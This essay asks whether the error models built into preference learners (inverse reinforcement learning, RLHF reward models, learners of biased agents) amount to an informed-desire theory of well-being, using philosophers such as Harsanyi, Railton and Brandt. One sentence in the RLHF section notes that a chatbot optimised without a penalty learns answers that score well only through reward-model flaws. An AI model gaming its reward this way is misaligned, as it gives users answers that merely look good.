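# Do the rationality assumptions of preference learners amount to an informed-desire theory of well-being?

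## What preference learners assume about human error, and the three main theories of well-being

A preference learner is a computer system that infers what a person values from her choices, comparisons or ratings. Route planners, recommendation feeds and chatbots all rely on some form of preference learner. The learner produces a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the person supposedly values more. Engineers can then build a second system that acts to increase that number.

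People do not always choose what they value. They misread labels, give in to temptation and click in a hurry. Anyone who builds a preference learner therefore has to supplement the data with an assumption about how choices go wrong, and that assumption determines which of a person's choices count as expressions of her values and which as mistakes. In the long-running philosophical debate about well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, one position holds that a person's good is whatever she would want if she were informed and reasoning well. A reward function with the mistakes taken out sounds much like that. Whether the similarity goes beyond wording depends on what preference learners assume.

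### From behaviour to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In chess, the reward is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most tasks have no such score. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention robots that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear what reward to write down. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system instead observes someone who already does the task and searches for a reward function that would explain her behaviour.

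For the search, the system needs a formal description of her situation. The usual one, a Markov decision process, consists of the states she can be in, the actions she can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. From these one can work out the long-run value of each action:

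Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the state that follows)

Here the value of a state is its value if she chooses well from there on. A perfectly rational person always takes the action with the highest Q. An inverse learner starts with the actions and searches for an r that gives them the highest Q. Economists have estimated such models since the 1980s, calling them dynamic discrete choice models, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same equations. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

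Perfect rationality is too strict an assumption for real data. Under it, a commuter's single trip on the slow road would rule out every reward function on which the fast road is better. Designers therefore assume noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, in which the person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(α·Q(s,a)). When α is zero, she picks at random, and as α grows, she comes closer to picking the best action every time. In between, she makes errors, but less often when more is at stake, and her errors are not systematically biased.

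How much the accuracy of this picture matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when the aim is to get a robot to copy a skill, the inferred reward need not match what the demonstrator wanted, as long as the robot performs well. The match is essential when the aim is to find out what someone prefers. Questions about well-being arise when designers intend the reward function to describe a particular person and then use it to serve her.

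### The comparison formula

Chatbots learn people's preferences mostly from comparisons. In the experiments behind *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a program's behaviour and marked which she preferred, or that they were equally good, or that she could not compare them. (The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of their data.) They then fitted a reward function r to the answers with this formula:

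P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that the person picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73; at 2 points it is 0.88, and at 5 it is more than 0.99. Chess uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings in the same way to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The formula is noisy rationality applied to a choice between two options. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and economists call it the binary logit.

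The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the formula as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the steps. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Engineers adjust the reward model's scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under the formula. They then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, it would learn to give answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

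The formula treats only random error as noise, so a learner that relies on it alone counts systematic error as preference. If a labeller judges the same pair a hundred times and picks A on 73 of them, the learner infers a gap of 1 and treats the 27 picks of B as scatter around it. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), similarly describes expressed preferences as a noisy reflection of each item's underlying strength. But errors show up as scatter only if they go in both directions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most labellers do this most of the time, more data won't average the error out, and r will include confidence as something people value.

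Evenly split votes raise a related problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, observes that two answers can split the votes because they are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that takes effort to notice. A fluent answer with a subtle falsehood in it is the obvious case. The comparison formula gives both pairs a gap near zero. Xing instead writes the log-odds of a choice as

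default + attention × true gap,

where the default covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Comparisons alone cannot separate these quantities. Pick any reward function at all, Xing proves, and some set of defaults makes it fit the data exactly.

Other kinds of data, such as response times, can help. Xing looks at an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars lay closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, so response times carry information about the size of the gap that the choices lack. But the experimenters had set the angles and knew the right answer, whereas nobody has an answer key for what a person values.

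The same formula also fits different explanations of why people's choices vary. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually assume that the person maximises perfectly and that her choices look random only because she knows things the observer does not, such as what she is in the mood for. On that explanation, none of the 27 picks of B is a mistake. On the Boltzmann explanation they are slips, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how odd those slips would be, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person must know the exact value of every option and can go wrong only in choosing. Because the equations are the same on both explanations, calling a low-scoring choice a mistake is an interpretation added to the formula.

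Some researchers have tried to improve preference learners by building in specific human failings. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start with the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that allows only for random slips may predict her behaviour well and still get her values wrong. Their learner allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1+kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. In their simulated neighbourhood, someone sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Each place has an immediate utility and a delayed one, which makes the doughnuts especially tempting at close range.

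Given three trips, two ending in doughnuts and one at the café, the learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A learner that doesn't model the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. The two learners reach different conclusions from the same trips because their designers allowed for different kinds of error.

### Planners, rewards and a no-free-lunch theorem

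Perhaps a learner could work out the kind of error from behaviour as well, so that nobody has to build it in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it cannot. They divide a person into two parts. R is her reward function. p is her planner, meaning the process, biases included, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Her behaviour is a policy π, a complete rule for what she does in each state, and the two parts have to reproduce it:

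p(R) = π

To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they suppose that it is given π in full, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The learner then only has to split π into p and R.

They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. So even a perfect record of someone's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Mathematicians call results of this type "no free lunch" theorems because they show that a method cannot work without assumptions.

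Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy.

- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless. She values nothing and simply behaves as she does.
- The reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner is greedy, always taking the action with the most immediate reward. She has never made a mistake in her life.
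- The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always takes the action with the least reward. She hates everything she does and unfailingly picks the worst option open to her.

All of them predict her behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust give a noisy counterpart of the woman who never errs, in which the reward of each action equals the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. The model then matches every choice frequency exactly.

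Specialists in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. One is harmless, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change which action is best. Another arises from watching a person in a single environment, and it shrinks when she moves to a new one. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the planner is known. If the planner is also unknown, observing more environments does not reduce the ambiguity. The possible damage is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result showing that, whatever an assistant does, it falls short under some reward function by at least half of the largest shortfall possible. Since behaviour rules out no reward function, it cannot rule out that one.

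The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as physicists do. A blog post on the paper, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, describes a hypothetical theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could count against the angels, but people reject them because the theory is simpler without them. This choice has no practical effect in physics, since the predictions are the same, but the choice between reward functions matters a great deal. An AI system that maximises one reward function may behave very differently from a system that maximises another, even if both functions fit past behaviour well.

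Simplicity also favours the wrong pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying p to R produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. Each degenerate pair consists of π plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A sensible account of a person has to include much more, such as how far an irrelevant number in her head shifts what she will pay for something, and why the shift seems to be bigger for chocolate than for wine.

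Whatever the sensible pair is, reversing the sign of both its reward function and its planner gives another pair that fits the behaviour just as well. The reversed pair is barely longer to describe, but it attributes to the person the opposite of everything she wants.

The theorem is trivial and certain, but the argument about simplicity depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one individual who hears a new argument. The sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture and is a serious problem by itself. Counting a program's running time along with its length does not make the appeal to simplicity work.

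Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and judge her chances from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge her chances from his confident manner. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each explains the call. Inspecting the decision procedure in Alice's head could show which explanation is right, but only to someone who already knows which parts of it represent the cards, Bob and winning.

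Yet people regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Examples include assuming noisy rationality and treating steep discounting of the future as a bias rather than as part of what the person values.

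They liken their result to David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. The comparison helps up to a point, but it treats the person's reward function as the "ought", and what a person wants seems to be another fact about her, distinct from what is good for her. So calling an assumption "normative" does not by itself show that a designer who adopts it has taken a view about anyone's good.

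### The salad and the doughnut

An example shows how much freedom the theorem leaves. A person orders a salad for lunch a day ahead. The next day, at the counter, she takes a doughnut.

Hyperbolic discounting produces reversals of this kind. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym and exercise. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1+t) of its value. Beforehand, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home. Skalse and Abate remark that it is no longer clear which course is "best", because her ranking depends on when she makes it.

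Here are two accounts of the lunch. In Model A, the doughnut brings a pleasure of 10 and later discomfort of 8 (a sluggish afternoon, say), and the salad brings a pleasure of 4. Her failing is that she gives half weight to anything not happening now. In Model B, the later discomfort is only 4, and she always gives it full weight. Her failing is a weak imagination, which makes her give half weight to the pleasures of eating when she pictures them a day ahead.

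| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut at the counter | 10 − 8/2 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Salad at the counter | 4 | 4 |
| Doughnut a day ahead | 10/2 − 8/2 = 1 | 10/2 − 4 = 1 |
| Salad a day ahead | 4/2 = 2 | 4/2 = 2 |
| Doughnut without distortion | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Salad without distortion | 4 | 4 |

At the counter, both models assign 6 to the doughnut and 4 to the salad. A day ahead, both assign 2 to the salad and 1 to the doughnut. Their predictions still match when noise is added, because the comparison formula uses only the difference between the two values. On either model, she takes the doughnut at the counter with probability 0.88 and orders the salad in advance with probability 0.73. The models differ only when the distortion is removed. Model A then ranks the salad first, 4 to 2, which implies that she made her mistake at the counter. Model B ranks the doughnut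 first, 6 to 4, so on that model her mistake was ordering the salad the day before.

Changing the menu does not help distinguish the two models. Suppose a food gives pleasure x and, under Model A, later harm y. Its value under Model A is then x − y/2 at the counter and x/2 − y/2 a day ahead. Under Model B the harm is half as large, but the food's value at both times is the same as under Model A, for every x and y.

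A better test would wait until she feels sluggish in the afternoon, then offer to relieve the sluggishness if she gives up an immediate treat worth 6. Neither the relief nor the treat is delayed, so she should usually accept under Model A (8 against 6) and refuse under Model B (4 against 6). If she accepts, that is evidence against Model B as it stands. But its defender can add that people give discomfort double weight while they are feeling it, and the two models agree again. The theorem guarantees that a repair of this kind always exists. A critic could fairly call the repair contrived, but that objection rests on a view about which planners are plausible, which is a normative assumption.

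A learner that uses only the comparison formula and doesn't model distortion would reach yet another answer. If its data contain equal numbers of advance orders and counter choices and it pools them, the doughnut is chosen about 57 per cent of the time, and the learner infers a slight preference for it, a gap of about 0.3.

The designer's choice of account makes a practical difference. An assistant built on Model A would hold her to the salad, and one built on Model B would cancel the advance order. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes two starker cases. In one, a learner infers that a man does not really want his daily coffee and drinks it only because of some limitation. In the other, a learner infers that people really want heroin, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it, and that they are making a mistake by not trying it.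 Most people would accept the first inference at least sometimes but reject the second outright. They may be relying on a belief about what is good for people.

### Hedonism, desire theories and objective lists

A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. Money, for example, is normally good for her only because of what it brings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the three main families of theory in *AI Wellbeing*, where they ask whether software could have well-being.

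Hedonists hold that a person's good consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. They use both words broadly, so pain includes nausea, depression and itching, and pleasure includes the satisfaction of finishing a crossword as well as the taste of chocolate cake. Philosophers disagree about what such different pleasures have in common. Some say they share a quality of feeling. Others say a sensation is pleasant when the person having it wants to be having it, which brings hedonism rather close to its main rival, the desire theory. The best-known objection to hedonism involves an imaginary machine that would give people any experience they like for as long as they like, but using it would mean no longer getting what they want in the real world. Many people judge that life in the machine would be worse for them than life outside it, even though it would contain more pleasure.

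According to desire theories, a person's good consists in getting what she wants. These theories easily explain why someone who wants only peace and quiet, and gets it, may live well without many sensory pleasures. They also fit the thought that what is good for a person should have some connection with what she finds attractive. The standard difficulty is that desires can be ill-informed. For example, a man who doesn't know he is allergic to cherries may want a slice of cherry pie, but he is no better off when he gets it. Actual-desire theorists still appeal to what people in fact want, so they have to deal with such cases in some other way. Informed-desire theorists hold that a person's good consists in getting what she would want if she were adequately informed and reasoning well.

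Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Their lists typically include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and many people would add health. The theory can explain why a contented life of ignorance and isolation might still be missing something. Its critics ask why these items are on the list and not others, and how to weigh one against another. They also doubt that something can be good for a person who is completely indifferent to it. Perfectionists, who hold a similar view, answer the first question by deriving the list from human nature. They think it is good for a human being to develop and exercise the capacities that make her human.

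The theories largely agree about everyday cases. A person with close friends usually enjoys them and wants them, so the friendships are good for her according to all three kinds of theory. The theories can disagree when a person wants something she doesn't enjoy, or has something worthwhile that she neither wants nor enjoys. A preference learner must handle such cases whenever it treats a choice as a mistake.

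A designer who adopts Model A treats the doughnut as a mistake. She could be described as having worked out what the customer would want if the customer weighed the sluggish afternoon properly. That makes her look like an informed-desire theorist, even if she has never heard the term. But she might reply that she was only trying to get the customer's psychology right and had no opinion about what was good for the customer. Rawat gives that reply some support, warning that optimising for learned preferences is not welfare analysis unless there are grounds for reading the learned reward as more than a summary of choices. A hedonist could also use Model A without changing a figure, by reading the 10, the 8 and the 4 as amounts of pleasure and discomfort. An objective-list theorist could read them as amounts of enjoyment and health. The question is whether deciding which choices are mistakes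 commits a designer to the informed-desire theory, to some other theory of well-being, or to none.

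## The case that the assumptions are an informed-desire theory

The case for calling the designer an informed-desire theorist is short enough to set out in steps.

1. A preference learner built to serve a person has to separate what she values from her mistakes.
2. It counts a choice as a mistake when the choice comes from a false belief, poor planning or weakness of will.
3. So the reward function it learns describes what she would choose if she believed the truth, planned well and resisted temptation.
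4. The system that uses the reward function promotes whatever scores highest, as her good.
5. According to the informed-desire theory, a person's good is what she would want if she were adequately informed and reasoning well.
6. So whoever builds such a learner has adopted the informed-desire theory, whatever she calls it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the first step of the argument by showing that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from her mistakes. The argument also requires that the errors preference learners model match the conditions informed-desire theorists lay down, and that what a person would choose without error is what is good for her.

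### What the philosophers' definitions require

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended a preference-based utilitarianism, faced a problem much like the designer's in the 1970s. He accepted a principle of "preference autonomy", on which only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately determine what is good or bad for her. He therefore had no outside test for irrational wants, whereas a hedonist can call a want irrational when its object will not produce pleasure. Yet he thought it absurd that we should be as obliged to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones.

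His solution, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), was to distinguish a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences. Her manifest preferences are those that show in her behaviour, including any that rest on factual errors, careless logic or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the right state of mind for choosing rationally. On this view, saying that she wants something bad for her means that it conflicts with her own deeper preferences.

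The designer of a preference learner is in much the same position. She has only the person's behaviour to go on, needs to discount some of it, and would rather not rely on her own idea of a good life to do so. Her vocabulary also overlaps with Harsanyi's. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he calls an actual preference "mistaken" when it disagrees with the preference the person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He adds that these informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, which is also a fair description of a reward function.

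Two of Harsanyi's cases correspond to errors that learners model. Ron has pneumonia and wants medication B because he wrongly believes it works better than A. B would do him almost no good, and his informed preference is for A. A drug addict may know all the facts, conclude that he would be better off without the drug and still take it whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi accepts the conclusion he reached on reflection as his real preference, at least if the addict shows he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help. If another addict thinks it over carefully and decides to carry on, carrying on is his informed preference.

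The philosopher Peter Railton gave the idea its most elaborate form. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines that an ordinary person, A, has a counterpart, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no errors in choosing means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if she were about to find herself in A's place. This can differ from what A+ wants for herself, since she has no use for more information, for example, but A may need it badly. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest identified in this way.

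In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want him to drink clear liquids, even knowing how unappealing Lonnie finds them.

Richard Brandt's test is less demanding. According to James Griffin's entry *Happiness* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the test counts a desire as informed if the person has it when she is aware of all the relevant facts and makes no logical error. In an essay in Miller and Williams's *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982), Brandt extends the criticism to things people want for their own sake. A child who hears his parents pity the neighbours because their son repairs motorcycles may grow up averse to the trade and miss the career that would have made him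 happy. Such an aversion might not survive correction.

Griffin thinks that facts and logic are not enough. He borrows John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. The man accepts that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, and he makes no logical error, but he still wants to count. Most people would doubt that success improves his life, except by sparing him the anxiety he would feel if he were stopped. Griffin therefore considers a stricter requirement, that a desire be formed in proper appreciation of the nature of its object. He also sees a drawback, because this requirement shifts importance from the person's having the desire to what the desire is for.

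### A learner that models temptation and ignorance

The learner that Evans and colleagues built suits the argument best, because it models a person's errors explicitly. It describes her by five settings: a utility function U (another name for a reward function), her beliefs p about the world, a discount rate k, a noise level α and a type Y. The type specifies whether she discounts the future hyperbolically and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated about it. At the start, all values of each setting within a bounded range are equally likely. The learner then takes as data her route around a small grid of streets as she looks for lunch, and adjusts the probability of each combination of settings according to how well that combination predicts the route.

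Hyperbolic discounters, like the person who joins the gym and then goes home, change their minds as a reward or a cost comes closer. A naive discounter does not expect this reversal because she assumes she will later weigh the options as she does now, while a sophisticated discounter predicts it correctly.

Some made-up numbers show how the two types behave in the model. With k = 1, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1+d) of its value. A doughnut gives a reward of 10 on arrival and −6 one step later. A meal at the vegetarian café gives 8 on arrival and another 8 one step later. The shortest route from the start to the café takes 5 steps and passes a doughnut shop after 3.

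Alice is naive. At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 to her and the café 8/6 + 8/7 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café, still 2 steps away, is worth 8/3 + 8/4 = 4.7, so she goes in.

Beth has the same utilities but is sophisticated. She knows that she would end up eating a doughnut on the short route, so she values it at only 1.3. She takes a 7-step detour that avoids the shop because it is worth 8/8 + 8/9 = 1.9. If the detour were closed, she would do better to go straight to a second doughnut shop 2 steps from the start, which is worth 10/3 − 6/4 = 1.8. She would expect to eat a doughnut either way, and the second shop is closer.

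Without discounting, the café is worth 16 to both women and the doughnut 4. The learner estimates these undiscounted values from the women's choices. It infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

The third step of the argument can then be written as a program that keeps U as the learner inferred it, sets k to zero, makes α very large and replaces p with the truth. The program returns the path the person would take if she made none of the modelled errors. In Alice's case, that path goes past the doughnuts to the café. This makes "what she would choose if she were informed and reasoning well" precise, but only for a few streets and a few kinds of error.

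False beliefs enter through p. Suppose there is also a noodle shop, which is closed, and the learner does not know whether Beth knew this. Then she may instead have made the detour because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. If she did think so, her path makes most sense when noodles rank high in U, but if she knew the shop was closed, the learner can infer nothing from it about how much she likes noodles.

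The three trips behind the 0.59 posterior combine these patterns. On the one trip that ends at the café, Beth takes the long way round, which she would have had no reason to do if she simply liked doughnuts better. The learner treats this detour somewhat as Harsanyi treats the addict's visit to a doctor, as a sign that the person is serious about a preference she keeps failing to act on. Still, a posterior of 0.59 (give or take 0.05) is weak support. It rises if the designer gives very noisy choices a lower prior probability, so it partly reflects the designer's opinion of how random people are.

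Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to people to check whether the inferences were plausible. In their first experiment, 120 participants saw two trips suggesting that the walker preferred the café, and then either the walk that ends in doughnuts or the detour. Participants rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the walk that ended in doughnuts and avoiding temptation highest for the detour, above explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

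The second experiment left out the earlier trips and did not tell participants whether the walker knew which shops were open. Thirty-one participants saw the walk to the doughnut shop and 40 saw the detour, and they wrote their own explanations. The three leading explanations in each case were the same for the participants and the model, but false beliefs and plain preferences now ranked above temptation. For example, the walker might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, or might have liked the second one more. So an observer can attribute the same walk to weakness of will or to ignorance, depending on what they already believe about the walker.

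In the third experiment, 50 people saw all three trips, and 27 of them (54 per cent) inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 per cent, but a share of people is only loosely comparable to a model's confidence. A fair coin tossed 50 times would also come up heads at least 27 times about a third of the time. Still, the result suggests that many people don't simply count visits.

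The experiments support the claim that the learner infers preferences roughly as people do. They don't bear on well-being, because the researchers asked which place the walker preferred, not which meal was better for him.

### Matching the errors to the conditions

Later work has mostly added to the list of errors. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 2018 learner by Cundy and Filan that allows for the biases of people who plan hierarchically, breaking a task into parts and planning each part. In related work, Hula and colleagues had players of simple economic games infer how impulsive their opponents were and how far ahead they planned. Xing's 2026 model of limited attention also allows for people failing to notice how much better one option is.

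Most of these errors have a counterpart in the philosophers' definitions.

| Error in the model | The same setting without the error | Condition it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a closed shop is open | Beliefs agree with the facts | All the relevant information |
| Not foreseeing one's own temptation | Correct predictions of one's later choices | Full knowledge of one's own psychology |
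| Hyperbolic discounting | k = 0 | A state of mind suited to rational choice |
| Planning too few steps ahead, or in rigid parts | A search through every route | Careful reasoning and unlimited powers of thought |
| Random slips | α very large | No errors in choosing means to ends |
| Overlooking a merit that takes effort to notice | Full attention | Vivid knowledge, or proper appreciation of the object |

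The match is closest for false beliefs. Ron would take medication A if he knew what his doctor knows, and a learner that models his false belief infers that he wants what the medication would do for him. Naivety fits nearly as well, since it is a false belief about oneself, and Railton explicitly gives the idealized self, A+, full knowledge of the actual person's psychology.

Hyperbolic discounting fits less well. Beth makes no factual error and predicts her own behaviour perfectly. She cares less about what comes later, and a person can do that while knowing every relevant fact and reasoning correctly. She would not obviously fail Brandt's test of facts and logic. Harsanyi's theory fits her case better because it also requires the right state of mind. A designer who sets k to zero has in effect decided that the right state of mind is an impartial one, in which lunch tomorrow matters as much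 as lunch today. Brandt's conditions alone would give the designer no grounds for removing the discounting.

The assumption of limited attention comes closest to what Griffin requires, but it is still not very close. Xing's model can correct for someone who overlooks a falsehood in a fluent answer, but not for the man who counts blades of grass, because he has already looked at the grass closely. Every learner in the table would infer from his counting that he values it.

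The argument weakens where nobody lists the errors in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a learner, from a paper submitted to a conference in 2019, that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts its planner until the planner reproduces the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Its designers assumed that people are close to noisily rational and counted whatever departure the program found as error, without ever saying that false beliefs or weak will were mistakes. One can describe the result as the choices of a better reasoner, but nobody chose the standard of better reasoning by thinking about what it is to be informed.

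### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Even when designers list the errors, learners range from removing many of them to removing almost none. To help identify which desire theory each learner resembles, we can use the distinction between actual, informed and ideal preferences in Fumagalli's (2025) *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Actual preferences are those a person happens to have in the situation. Informed preferences are those she can form with accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

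Informed and ideal preferences both have to meet conditions of information and consistency. One consistency condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. An ideal-preference theorist insists on full information and full consistency, whereas an informed-preference theorist accepts lesser degrees of each and can let the required amount of information vary with the person and the choice. Harsanyi's true preferences are ideal by this standard, and Fumagalli quotes them as an example. The preferences of Railton's A+ seem to be ideal too. The usual label "informed-desire theory" covers both views.

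A learner that treats all error as noise stays close to people's actual preferences. The comparison formula assumes that a labeller prefers the option she chooses most often, however ill-informed she is, and corrects only for random variation in her choices. On the economists' reading of the formula, it does not correct even for that. The extreme case is the degenerate explanation on which a person's reward is 1 for whatever she does. A designer who adopted this explanation would hold a pure actual-desire theory, and her assistant would never have a reason to interfere with anyone.

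Learners that model biases infer preferences that are close to informed preferences but only partly informed. Alice's U excludes the effects of discounting and of false beliefs about opening hours, but it still reflects gaps in her knowledge of nutrition and any taste she picked up because her friends thought it sophisticated, which Harsanyi would call spurious. A designer can correct for ignorance but not impatience, or the reverse, so these learners can't be ranked on a single scale from less to more informed.

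In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, so far as those wants agree. This proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, lies near the ideal end because these changes go well beyond removing a few named biases. Yudkowsky was concerned with humanity as a whole and with what goal to give such an AI, so his proposal only resembles an ideal-preference theory of one person's good.

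So the argument's conclusion is too coarse. A designer who uses the comparison formula in a chatbot's reward model and corrects for nothing else has not adopted an informed-desire theory, because her learner does not infer what anyone would want if informed. At most, she has adopted something close to an actual-desire theory, perhaps without noticing. The informed-desire reading is most plausible for learners like that of Evans and colleagues.

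### From "would choose" to "good for her"

Suppose the match is good enough for those learners, leaving aside whether removing a person's errors is the same as informing her. The argument still needs its fourth step, that what she would choose without error is what is good for her. The earlier steps concern only her psychology. The learner can infer that Alice would have gone to the café if she had not discounted the future, but this implies nothing about whether the café would have been better for her.

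Designers seldom defend the step, though some come close to taking it. Evans and colleagues write that AI systems could improve people's lives by helping them choose, and that such systems therefore need to act reliably on people's preferences and values. This makes sense if acting on people's properly inferred preferences tends to improve their lives, even if a better life does not consist in getting what one prefers.

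Harsanyi thinks that if a person's own preferences are the final authority on what is good for her, the claim that something she wants is bad for her only makes sense as a claim about what she would want if she were better informed. A hedonist will disagree and say that a thing is bad for her because it causes her pain.

Railton gives two reasons, and they seem stronger. The first is that people take the advice of their better-informed selves seriously. Someone who wonders whether what she wants is really good for her usually suspects that she knows too little or has not thought clearly. Her worry would fade if she learned that, with full information, she would still want herself to want it, and it would grow if she learned the opposite. The second reason is that informed wants explain how people fare. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while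 Lonnie stays listless. Both acted on what they wanted, but Tad's wants were closer to what Tad-Plus would have wanted for him.

Fumagalli adds that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher payoffs. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money. But "tends to" suggests a correlation, and we can notice a correlation between satisfied preferences and welfare only if we have some other way to assess welfare. Fumagalli grants that being informed and consistent does not by itself make satisfying a preference part of someone's welfare.

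Brandt shows that one can accept the correction of desires and still reject the fourth step. In the 1982 essay, he argues that the desire theory has a defect that the happiness theory avoids. A father wants to give his son the birthday present that will best satisfy the son's desires over his lifetime. The son is keen to learn Greek, and the father is choosing between a Greek lexicon and a ten-speed bicycle. Even if the father knew every desire his son would ever have, he would not know which to buy, because those desires change. Next year the boy may have lost interest in Greek, and in middle age he may wish he had kept it up. Brandt finds no plausible rule for deciding which moment's desires count, whereas one can in principle add up the boy's happiness at each moment.

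Harsanyi answers that only a person's present informed preferences count. The learner of Evans and colleagues instead avoids the problem by assuming that U stays fixed and only the discounts change as Alice walks. It therefore never treats a change in her choice as a change in what she wants. This is convenient in a model of one lunch, but over twenty years of a person's life it would be a very large assumption, and the father's difficulty would return.

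People also want things for others. In the same essay, Brandt takes up an argument by Mark Overvold about self-sacrifice. If satisfying any of my desires made me better off, then every successful action I took would benefit me, including dying for a principle, and self-sacrifice would be impossible. Correcting my errors does not solve this, since a well-informed person may still choose to die for a principle. Overvold suggests, roughly, counting only desires for states of affairs that entail that the person is alive. Preference learners have no such filter. If Beth gives away her lunch money with full information and a steady will, the reward function will rank giving it away above lunch. A system that maximised that function would do what Beth wanted, but it would be odd to call the missed lunch good for her.

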